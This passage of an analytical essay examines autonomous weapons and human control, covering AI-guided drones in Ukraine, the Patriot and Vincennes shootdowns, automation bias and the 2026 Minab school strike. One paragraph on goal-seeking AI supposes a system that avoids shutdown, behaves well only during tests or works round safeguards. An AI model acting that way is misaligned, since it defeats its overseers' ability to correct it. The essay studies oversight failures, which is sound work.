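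The missing antenna rules out a pilot using radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Nvidia confirmed to the *Times* that the photographs showed its module. The module doesn't prove much by itself, because a computer like this could be matching terrain, and Ukraine has found the same one in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The list of target types is much better evidence, because a drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't need one. Together these findings make a fairly strong case that the drones could pick targets.

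The account of what this drone did on 6 July is still an inference. The *Times* photographed modules in the wreckage of two other drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The investigators all came from one side of the war. No published log shows that the software had recognised a propane tank, or started searching for one, before the crash.

According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* also says it hit a wall before it reached the tanks. The victims apparently died because a cheap aircraft with a warhead flew into a wall, not because software mistook them for a target. A racing drone like MonoRace would probably have avoided the wall on a course it knew. The drone showed no superhuman ability, and speed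 had little to do with the crash. It had no video link, which might have allowed a pilot to steer round the building or turn away.

How much the drone chose is also debatable. Its operators had sent it to a specific petrol station, and it was supposed to select only the final aiming point. The propane tanks at that station might count as a group that people had already picked, under the reading of a "specific group of targets" that the chair recorded at the Geneva talks. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar, quoted by The Insider, more cautiously describes the strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. People had already made the most dangerous decision by choosing a petrol station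 in a city, and the drone could easily have killed more people if it had flown perfectly into the propane tanks.

More cases are likely. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said the day after the strike that Russia had begun putting AI on ordinary Molniyas on all fronts, and that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026). "AI" may often mean last-mile guidance here, but if even one in a hundred of those drones could pick its own target, that would be 300 a month. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths have been reported so far. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI might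 take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

### Swarms

Ukraine also uses small groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, with software from a company called Swarmer. A typical mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which can each carry up to 25 small bombs. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the operator sets a zone, watches video from the reconnaissance drone, marks targets and orders the strike. The software then works out which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery charge and remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until the software detects that the target is destroyed.

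On this description, a person has chosen each target, so the swarm is closer to last-mile guidance than to the Chasiv Yar test. The Decoder, summarising the same newspaper report, says the operator marks only an area, which would make the swarm an autonomous weapon. The more detailed account is probably more reliable, but a news story can easily blur the difference between marking a target and marking an area.

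The operator can abort a mission, but the software lets the operator transmit only once a minute, to make the swarm harder to jam. A bomber flying at 15 metres a second would cover 900 metres between transmissions, so an order to stop could easily arrive too late. This raises the question of whether the operator has kept control. Swarmer has tested its software with up to 25 drones and was preparing a test with 100, and one operator could hardly watch a hundred targets as carefully as one or two.

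### Safer than a shell?

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that older weapons can't detect what they are about to hit. An unguided artillery shell fired at long range can easily land a hundred metres or more from its aim point, so gunners fire many of them, and each one explodes even if civilians have arrived in the meantime. A drone with a camera can attack a tank with a much smaller charge, and it can be programmed to hold off if it finds nothing that matches its target profile. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they don't shoot out of fear.

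The comparison with a shell seems right for a tank in open country, but it gets weaker as targets become harder to identify. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. A drone that used such software to find and attack people would cause a smaller explosion than a shell, but its camera would do little to protect civilians.

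A shell that misses usually lands near a point the gunner chose, so the gunner can leave a safety margin, but a searching drone can mistakenly strike anything in its search area that resembles the target. Shells that scatter within 200 metres of the aim point threaten about 0.13 square kilometres, whereas a drone that searches within five kilometres of a point covers about 79 square kilometres. The drone will strike only one spot in that area, but nobody knows beforehand which one.

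The argument also assumes that the drone replaces a shell. That is often true on a front line where artillery would otherwise fire, but autonomy also lets armies attack places where jamming used to stop their drones. For Zaporizhzhia, the fair comparison may be a piloted Molniya that would have lost its signal before reaching the petrol station.

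## How people lose control of a weapon that has no goals of its own

The third premise in the chain is that people cannot correct a weapon's errors in time. When that happens, they have lost control of it, but "loss of control" also has other meanings. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found US defence documents that apply the phrase to an enemy taking over a nuclear weapon, to stolen information and to near-misses in air combat. In writing about AI, it usually refers to a very capable system escaping its makers. A naval mine will never escape in that way, but it can sink the wrong ship without the navy that laid it being able to stop it.

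### Directing and stopping a weapon in time

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on loss of control rarely define control first. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving goals takes a loop in which somebody repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It also takes enough capacity, including speed, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't keep a room warm even though it has every part of the loop.

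The people responsible for a weapon control it if they can direct and stop it in the time available. They must be able to see what it is doing, recognise that something is wrong, and get an order to it that takes effect before the harm occurs. A sailor who has a stop button but only five seconds to act and an unclear track may still lack control.

Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. They also argue that control always belongs to somebody in particular, so a local commander may have full control of a weapon while a government that wanted no shots fired has lost control of events.

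Some definitions of loss of control are stricter. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Few drones or missiles would qualify, since most of them hit something, crash or run out of fuel within hours. Stix and colleagues grade cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A runaway drone seems to score low on persistence, but if the other side shoots back, the harm continues after the drone is gone.

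### Four failures

The simplest failure is a malfunction, in which a part breaks or the software contains a mistake. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which very rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the better rate would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most of these would presumably be minor, but nobody would know beforehand which ones could cause a serious failure.

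A weapon can also follow its instructions in a situation they were not written for. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there. One could call this a bug, and the boundary between this kind of failure and a malfunction is blurry. Safety engineers still find the distinction useful because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, a system can cause harm even when every component behaves as its makers intended. Checking the components one by one won't reveal that kind of problem.

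A third possibility is that the weapon and its instructions both work, but its users learn of a reason to call off the attack after launch and cannot recall the weapon. A Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours. If the two sides agree a ceasefire 20 minutes after launch, its crew may have no way to order it to stop. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antenna that could have received such an order.

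Finally, an enemy may deceive the weapon or take it over. This is the only one of the four failures in which somebody else may gain the control that the owner has lost. Scharre distinguishes hacking from "spoofing" (feeding a system false data) and "behavioral hacking" (exploiting its predictable habits). As an example of hacking, he describes two people who showed in 2015 that they could remotely operate the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. The program that lured KataGo into building doomed rings of stones used behavioral hacking.

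None of these ways of losing control requires the weapon to have goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), one of several recent studies of AI that does have goals, concentrates on "power-seeking" systems. It leaves out systems that are merely unpredictable, though it accepts that people could lose control of those too.

An AI with aims of its own might have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve them afterwards. It might therefore behave well during tests or look for ways round a safeguard. A mine has no aims, so if engineers add a timer that makes it harmless after a month, it will not try to defeat the timer. Some mines explode when somebody tries to disarm them, which looks like resistance, but this is caused by another switch. An enemy does have aims, however, and will look for a way round whatever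 the engineers add.

### Mines, missiles and a stray torpedo

Under the definition of loss of control, people can no longer direct or stop a weapon, which implies that they once could. But nobody could ever call back a simple contact mine, or most missiles after launch. Chin and colleagues mention a similar objection about AI, that people cannot lose control they never had.

Scharre divides control into predicting what a system will do and correcting it when it does something else. People who launch a weapon they can't recall depend entirely on the prediction. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. If the radar is there and nothing similar is nearby, the crew gets the result it wanted without correcting the missile, so it seems wrong to call this a loss of control.

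An attack in Serbia on 17 April 1999 shows what happens when the prediction is wrong. An American F-15E crew was using the camera in a guided weapon's nose to steer it towards coordinates where headquarters expected a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what appeared to be a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. If the crew had fired a weapon it could not steer, the crew would have lost control when the steeple came into view, even though the weapon itself would not have changed.

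So people lose control of a weapon they cannot recall when events depart from their prediction and they cannot correct the weapon, rather than at the moment of launch. Users of a HARM need their prediction to hold for a few minutes around one radar, while users of a mine may need theirs to hold for years and for every ship that passes. Diplomats recognised this problem in a 1907 treaty, which banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. The treaty also banned torpedoes that remained dangerous after missing their target.

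A stray torpedo is a clearer case. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship, but the torpedo curved round and came back. The captain saw and understood the error but could not stop the torpedo. He ordered emergency speed, but it hit the stern, and 78 men died. Navies later fitted torpedoes with devices that disable them if they turn back towards the submarine that fired them.

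A weapon can also cause trouble without attacking anything. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with the idea of "accidental mining", in which an autonomous weapon stops responding to commands but stays active, keeping everyone out of the area, including the side that deployed it.

### The damage before someone stops it

Scharre's main argument is that the danger of a failure depends on how much damage the weapon can do before a person intervenes, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's payload, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel and how long people take to correct it. He adds that armed forces should consider all weapons of one type together, since a software flaw in one is probably in the others.

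He puts this in words, but the core of it can be simplified to a product:

W = N × r × T × p

Here W is the expected number of wrong engagements, N is the number of weapons, r is the number of engagements each carries out per minute, T is the number of minutes until someone stops them, and p is the share of engagements that are wrong.

As an invented example, suppose 200 weapons each fire once every five minutes, and 20 minutes pass before someone stops them. They carry out 200 × 0.2 × 20 = 800 engagements. If 1 per cent are wrong, that makes 8 wrong engagements. If a shared fault (a flaw present in every copy) raises the error rate to 50 per cent, it makes 400. If someone stopped the same faulty weapons after two minutes, about 40 engagements would be wrong, which is why the time taken to stop the weapons matters so much.

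The example also shows how a test report that gives only the average error rate can make two sets of weapons look equally safe when they are not. Suppose that in one set, errors are independent and occur 1 per cent of the time. The chance of more than 20 wrong engagements among the 800 is then only about one in 10,000. In the other set, the error rate is 0.5 per cent on most days, but on one day in a hundred something unusual, such as an unfamiliar radar signal, triggers a shared fault and raises it to 50 per cent. The long-run average is still about 1 per cent, but there are about four wrong engagements on a normal day and about 400 on the bad day.

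Scharre argues that people are less prone to this because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. This is mostly right, though soldiers who receive the same false report can all make the same mistake. Even then, unlike identical copies of a program, each soldier has a separate chance to notice that something is odd.

Ammunition sets an upper limit. If the 200 weapons were single-use drones, they could attack at most 200 times, however long the fault lasted. Scharre illustrates this with four anti-radar weapons that share the same sensor and the same fault:

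- A HARM that mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one can do so only during its short flight, and the crew can decide not to fire another.
- A Harpy has hours and a wide area in which to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one.
- A drone that asks a person to approve each target might propose many wrong ones, but the person can refuse them or stop the mission after the first bad strike.
- A drone that needs no approval can continue until it has used all its missiles, perhaps over thousands of miles.

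Both drones were hypothetical in 2016, when Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". The argument has held up better than that remark. It doesn't depend on people preventing the first error, which they often won't do. Requiring their approval mainly keeps an error from being repeated many times.

An autonomous weapon that picks the wrong targets may well hit its own army's troops, which gives commanders a self-interested reason to be careful. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the prospect of friendly fire at machine speed encourages armed forces to keep people involved as a fail-safe. This somewhat weakens the second premise, that an advantage in speed leads armies to let machines choose targets.

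The product doesn't account for what the wrong engagements hit. Four hundred attacks on empty trucks might matter less than one on a neighbouring country's warship. W is therefore only a rough guide to the risk of accidental war, although 400 attacks in 20 minutes would be much harder to explain away than one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

No public record describes a large group of autonomous weapons failing in this way. The best-documented case of simple software running out of control happened at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the details. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

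Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody had retested Power Peg since.

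When trading began on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept trading long after it had filled each order. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Before the opening, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody had acted on them. The program kept trading while the technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so the fault spread to them.

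The repair raised N in the product from one server to as many as eight while T was still running. The technology was ordinary and the hardware worked. The old code did what its programmers had written, in a situation they had not foreseen. Knight could have disconnected the program at any point, but its staff did not understand the problem and had no guidance on when to disconnect.

Unlike a military at war, Knight had no enemy trying to make matters worse, and its mistakes lost money rather than killing people. A broker can also stop trading for an hour at a bearable cost, whereas a warship that switches off its missile defences during an attack may sink. Officers might therefore hesitate even longer than Knight's staff did, particularly if some of the targets are real.

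### Normal accidents and careful organisations

According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that such remedies are enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to avoid them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody expects, and "tightly coupled", meaning one failure quickly causes the next.

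His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

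Each fault was minor and, like Knight's faults, looks preventable in hindsight. Perrow argued that nobody could have listed all the combinations of faults beforehand. Scharre applies this to autonomous weapons and argues that having a person approve each attack loosens the coupling, because one failure no longer leads straight to the next.

He adds that it is hard to predict how often errors will occur, which matters because even rare errors add up over many encounters. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later.

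A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. "Inevitable over a long enough time" could mean an accident every ten years or every 10,000 years, and an armed force needs to know which. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some groups run hazardous systems with very few accidents. These groups train people thoroughly, expect failures and learn from near-misses. Knight did roughly the opposite. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and it fixed that problem without asking what else might send wrong orders.

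American submarines are the best military example. The US Navy lost 16 of them to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years the Navy lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Other improvements may explain part of the difference, but the difference is too large to dismiss and suggests that "inevitable" accidents can become very rare.

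It is much less certain whether armies could do the same with autonomous weapons. Scharre notes that the rest of the US military does not work like its submarine service, and that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Submarine crews also practise in peacetime under much the same water pressure they would face in war, while autonomous weapons would face enemies searching for their weak points. A navy could perhaps apply similar care to a few ship-defence systems, but this is harder to imagine for drones that carry a $70 guidance module and fly only once.

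## Why human supervision fails when weapons act in seconds

The third premise in the chain is that people cannot correct a weapon's errors in time. With the fastest weapons, the reason is that human reactions are too slow. But in several of the worst accidents on record, the people in charge had a minute or more, which is ample time to press a button. They mainly lacked a good reason to distrust what their screens showed.

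### How many seconds are left

A warship's radar can first pick up a missile skimming the waves when it comes over the horizon, roughly 20 km away. The missile then arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 22 seconds at 900 metres a second.

The supervisor doesn't get all of that time. The radar has to confirm the track, the launcher has to fire, and the interceptor has to fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance. The time left for judgement is

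J = (D − R)/v − R/u − s

where D is the distance at detection, R is the distance at which the ship needs to hit the missile, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and s is the time for tracking and launch.

In an invented but plausible example, R = 4 km, u = 800 metres a second and s = 8 seconds. The slower missile leaves 53 − 5 − 8 = 40 seconds for judgement, and the faster one leaves 18 − 5 − 8 = 5 seconds.

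A careful crew would also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. If it takes three seconds to see whether the first interceptor worked, the 40 seconds shrink to 29. A second shot at the faster missile is impossible, because the ship would have to launch its first interceptor four seconds before the missile appeared on the radar. Attackers tend to fire several missiles at once. If eight of the slower ones arrive together, the crew has an average of five seconds for each.

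Five seconds is enough to press a button but not to check anything, so the supervisor can only agree with the computer or guess.

Waiting for a person to act can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship carried a Phalanx gun, but the crew had not set it to automatic mode, and the ship never fired. The attack killed 37 sailors.

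### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies radar tracks, and the system, like the Phalanx, can fire by itself or wait for its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably hit all of them, according to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

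The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. A battery's software classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. The British board of inquiry found the classification criteria too broad because they covered anti-radar missiles worldwide, instead of only the few that Iraq might have had.

The crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile on their display. Their coded radio query got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown them a bomber returning home. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

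Operators were in the loop, and the inquiry found them fully trained. But their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the track had been a real missile, though, waiting might have killed the operators.

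On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared on the display, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough for the system to fire. On this account, the officer misunderstood which decisions people still controlled, and nobody consciously decided to shoot, so the time available to decide hardly mattered.

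The Defense Science Board explained why such rare errors were likely to happen somewhere. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that the Patriots engaged. With about 60 Patriot units operating, these flights could have led to millions of encounters between aircraft and radars.

The crews also had some reason to trust the machine. Nine of these eleven engagements were against real missiles, so a crew that always followed the machine on when to fire would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. That is a bad rate when the errors mean shooting at friendly aircraft, but a crew with a minute to decide and no other source of information would find it hard to beat.

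### Iran Air 655

People can also perform worse than their machines. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and missiles and guides the ship's weapons against them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's reports with the ship's own recordings. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots and answering radio queries with a civilian code. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and they identified it as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. One operator had seen a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas because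 the operator had left the query device pointing there.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. Its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. Fogarty thought stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, had watched the aircraft climb and judged it was no threat.

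The computer system was partly at fault. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive height readings during a battle. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Some later analysts think somebody looked up the wrong aircraft.

The *Vincennes* shootdown is often cited as an argument for more automation, since a machine that acted on its own recordings might have held its fire. That seems right for the *Vincennes*, whose crew should have believed their machine, but the crew that shot down the Tornado needed to doubt theirs. Neither a rule to trust the computer nor a rule to trust instinct would have prevented both shootdowns. The supervisors needed a way to tell whether the computer was right in each case.

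### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that announced events they needed to respond to, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, although they knew that the instruments were reliable.

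In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also made a difference. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could lead some of them to rely on it too much. But the participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so the result is only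 suggestive for trained crews.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues published a more dramatic result later in 2024. Their participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot then gave a random answer. When it differed from theirs, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, even though the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. However, people unsure of their own memory have some reason to take advice, and most would probably have learned to ignore the robot if they had seen how often it was right.

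Supervisors seldom see enough errors to learn from. If one target in 200 is wrong, an officer who reviews 100 targets has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no wrong ones. Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. So making a targeting system more accurate may make its supervisors worse at catching the errors that remain.

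### The school in Minab

These problems can also occur when people have more than seconds to decide. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media had earlier reported 168. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

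People approved the target and the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given, so no autonomous weapon was involved. The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is decision support, which means it organises information and makes suggestions to people, who then decide. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications on one screen. It can suggest which unit should attack a target and with which weapon, and an officer can then order the strike by clicking. Klare adds that Maven has worked since late 2024 with Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, and that the combination could produce ranked target lists. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create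 targets.

The error began with old data. The school building had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a US Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed it that way, although a fence had separated the two by 2016. The Americans had several chances to notice:

- Satellite pictures from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, who relays a Bloomberg investigation.
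- The school had a website and a local business listing, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.
- The Pentagon's target-development software contained warnings to recheck old intelligence. Officials ignored them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, whom The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites.
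- Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site, Erfan reports.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing and checking target lists used to take staff hours, but took minutes with Maven. Erfan reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. This closely resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's simulator. It seems to conflict with the account of ignored warnings, but both could be true if the warnings came from another part of the software, or if so many records were old that warnings were no longer informative.

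The Pentagon's inquiry is known mainly through leaks. By October 2026 the report had been nearly complete for months, and officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. According to Crust News, Bloomberg's sources described flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. In March, officials had called the strike "human error in wartime", and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because relying on a program for a check it doesn't perform is a human error. But Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike goes too far. The evidence may also be incomplete, because CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had for months put off ordering the usual intelligence review.

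United Nations experts were more critical. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes their finding of "recklessness". The US government rejects the report.

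The strike might well have happened without Maven. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without any help from AI, because planners had located another building wrongly and their databases still had the embassy at an old address. Maven seems to have changed the pace of targeting. It let the same number of people approve far more targets, and each approval became a weaker check. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This is a sensible fix, but it may also give staff another reason to assume that a target has already been checked.

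### People without machines, and better-trained people

One objection is that people make serious mistakes under stress even without automation. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger officer, describes one in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). Twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised them to shoot, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

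Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat because he thinks machines can't judge intentions among civilians. But he accepts that software might have changed the outcome that day by flagging contradictions between his sources. This seems a better use for software than recommending an action for somebody to approve, because it gives a tired officer reason to doubt rather than agree.

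Training and displays help. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy began researching decisions under stress and built a prototype display that showed the evidence for and against a contact being hostile. In simulated battles, experienced officers using it identified more of the critical contacts early and took more of the necessary defensive actions. Early identification should help crews both defend the ship and avoid shooting down airliners, though these are different tasks.

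In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown University found that the Army had tended to let the Patriot run automatically, while the Navy trained its Aegis crews to keep decisions in human hands and to understand what each mode of the system would do. The comparison makes a good case that an organisation's habits matter as much as its equipment. Still, in December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both crew members ejected and survived.

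Training also can't add seconds to J. A superbly trained officer with five seconds and one radar track is in much the same position as a mediocre one. Even a perfectly calm officer would make some fatal mistakes. If losing the ship and shooting down an airliner would be about equally bad, it makes sense for the officer to fire whenever the target is more likely than not to be hostile, and some of those targets will be airliners.

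### When a veto is real

A supervisor's veto is real if it would stop a fair share of the machine's errors. That depends heavily on whether the supervisor has information the machine lacks. Suppose software misses one outdated record in ten, and a reviewer with separate sources also misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, only one outdated record in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer only sees the same database on a better display, one in ten still gets through, and more review time doesn't change that.

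A person may need very little time to call off a strike if they have good independent evidence. The F-15E crew over Serbia were able to spare what looked like a church with only seconds left because they could see the target clearly and still steer the weapon. The staff who approved the Minab strike had much more time, but apparently none of them checked a recent image of the target.

Supervisors must also be able to say no in practice. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit it will rarely hold fire on a hunch, and an officer with hundreds of targets to approve by evening can't question many of them. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong in as many as 10 per cent of cases. According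 to the magazine, a check sometimes took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputes this and says analysts examined each target independently. If the magazine is right, people approved every strike, but their power to refuse was close to nominal.

Armed forces could measure how well supervisors catch a weapon's mistakes by inserting known false targets into exercises, at realistic rates and without warning, and counting how many of the attacks on them the supervisors stop. If a supervisor stops only one in ten, their approval is mostly a formality. The exercise would also have to count the real missiles that supervisors wrongly let through, since a supervisor who never allowed the weapon to fire would stop every attack on a false target.

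If a missile is flying at 900 metres a second, a ship's captain will almost certainly have too little time after detection to make meaningful use of a veto. The captain's last real decision comes earlier, in choosing whether to switch the ship's defences to automatic. The captain may then have hours to find out whether airliners cross the area, whether friendly aircraft have working transponders and whether an attack is likely at all. Once the system is on automatic, the captain is relying on those answers to remain true.

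## What happens when two automated forces react to each other

A mistaken attack is more dangerous when the force it hits can also fire without waiting for people. Each side's weapons may then keep returning fire, and the fighting could escalate before anyone on either side understands what started it. A flash war is fighting that escalates through automated reactions faster than people can intervene. It is the extreme case of the fourth premise in the chain, that errors provoke reactions from the other side and some of those reactions are also automatic.

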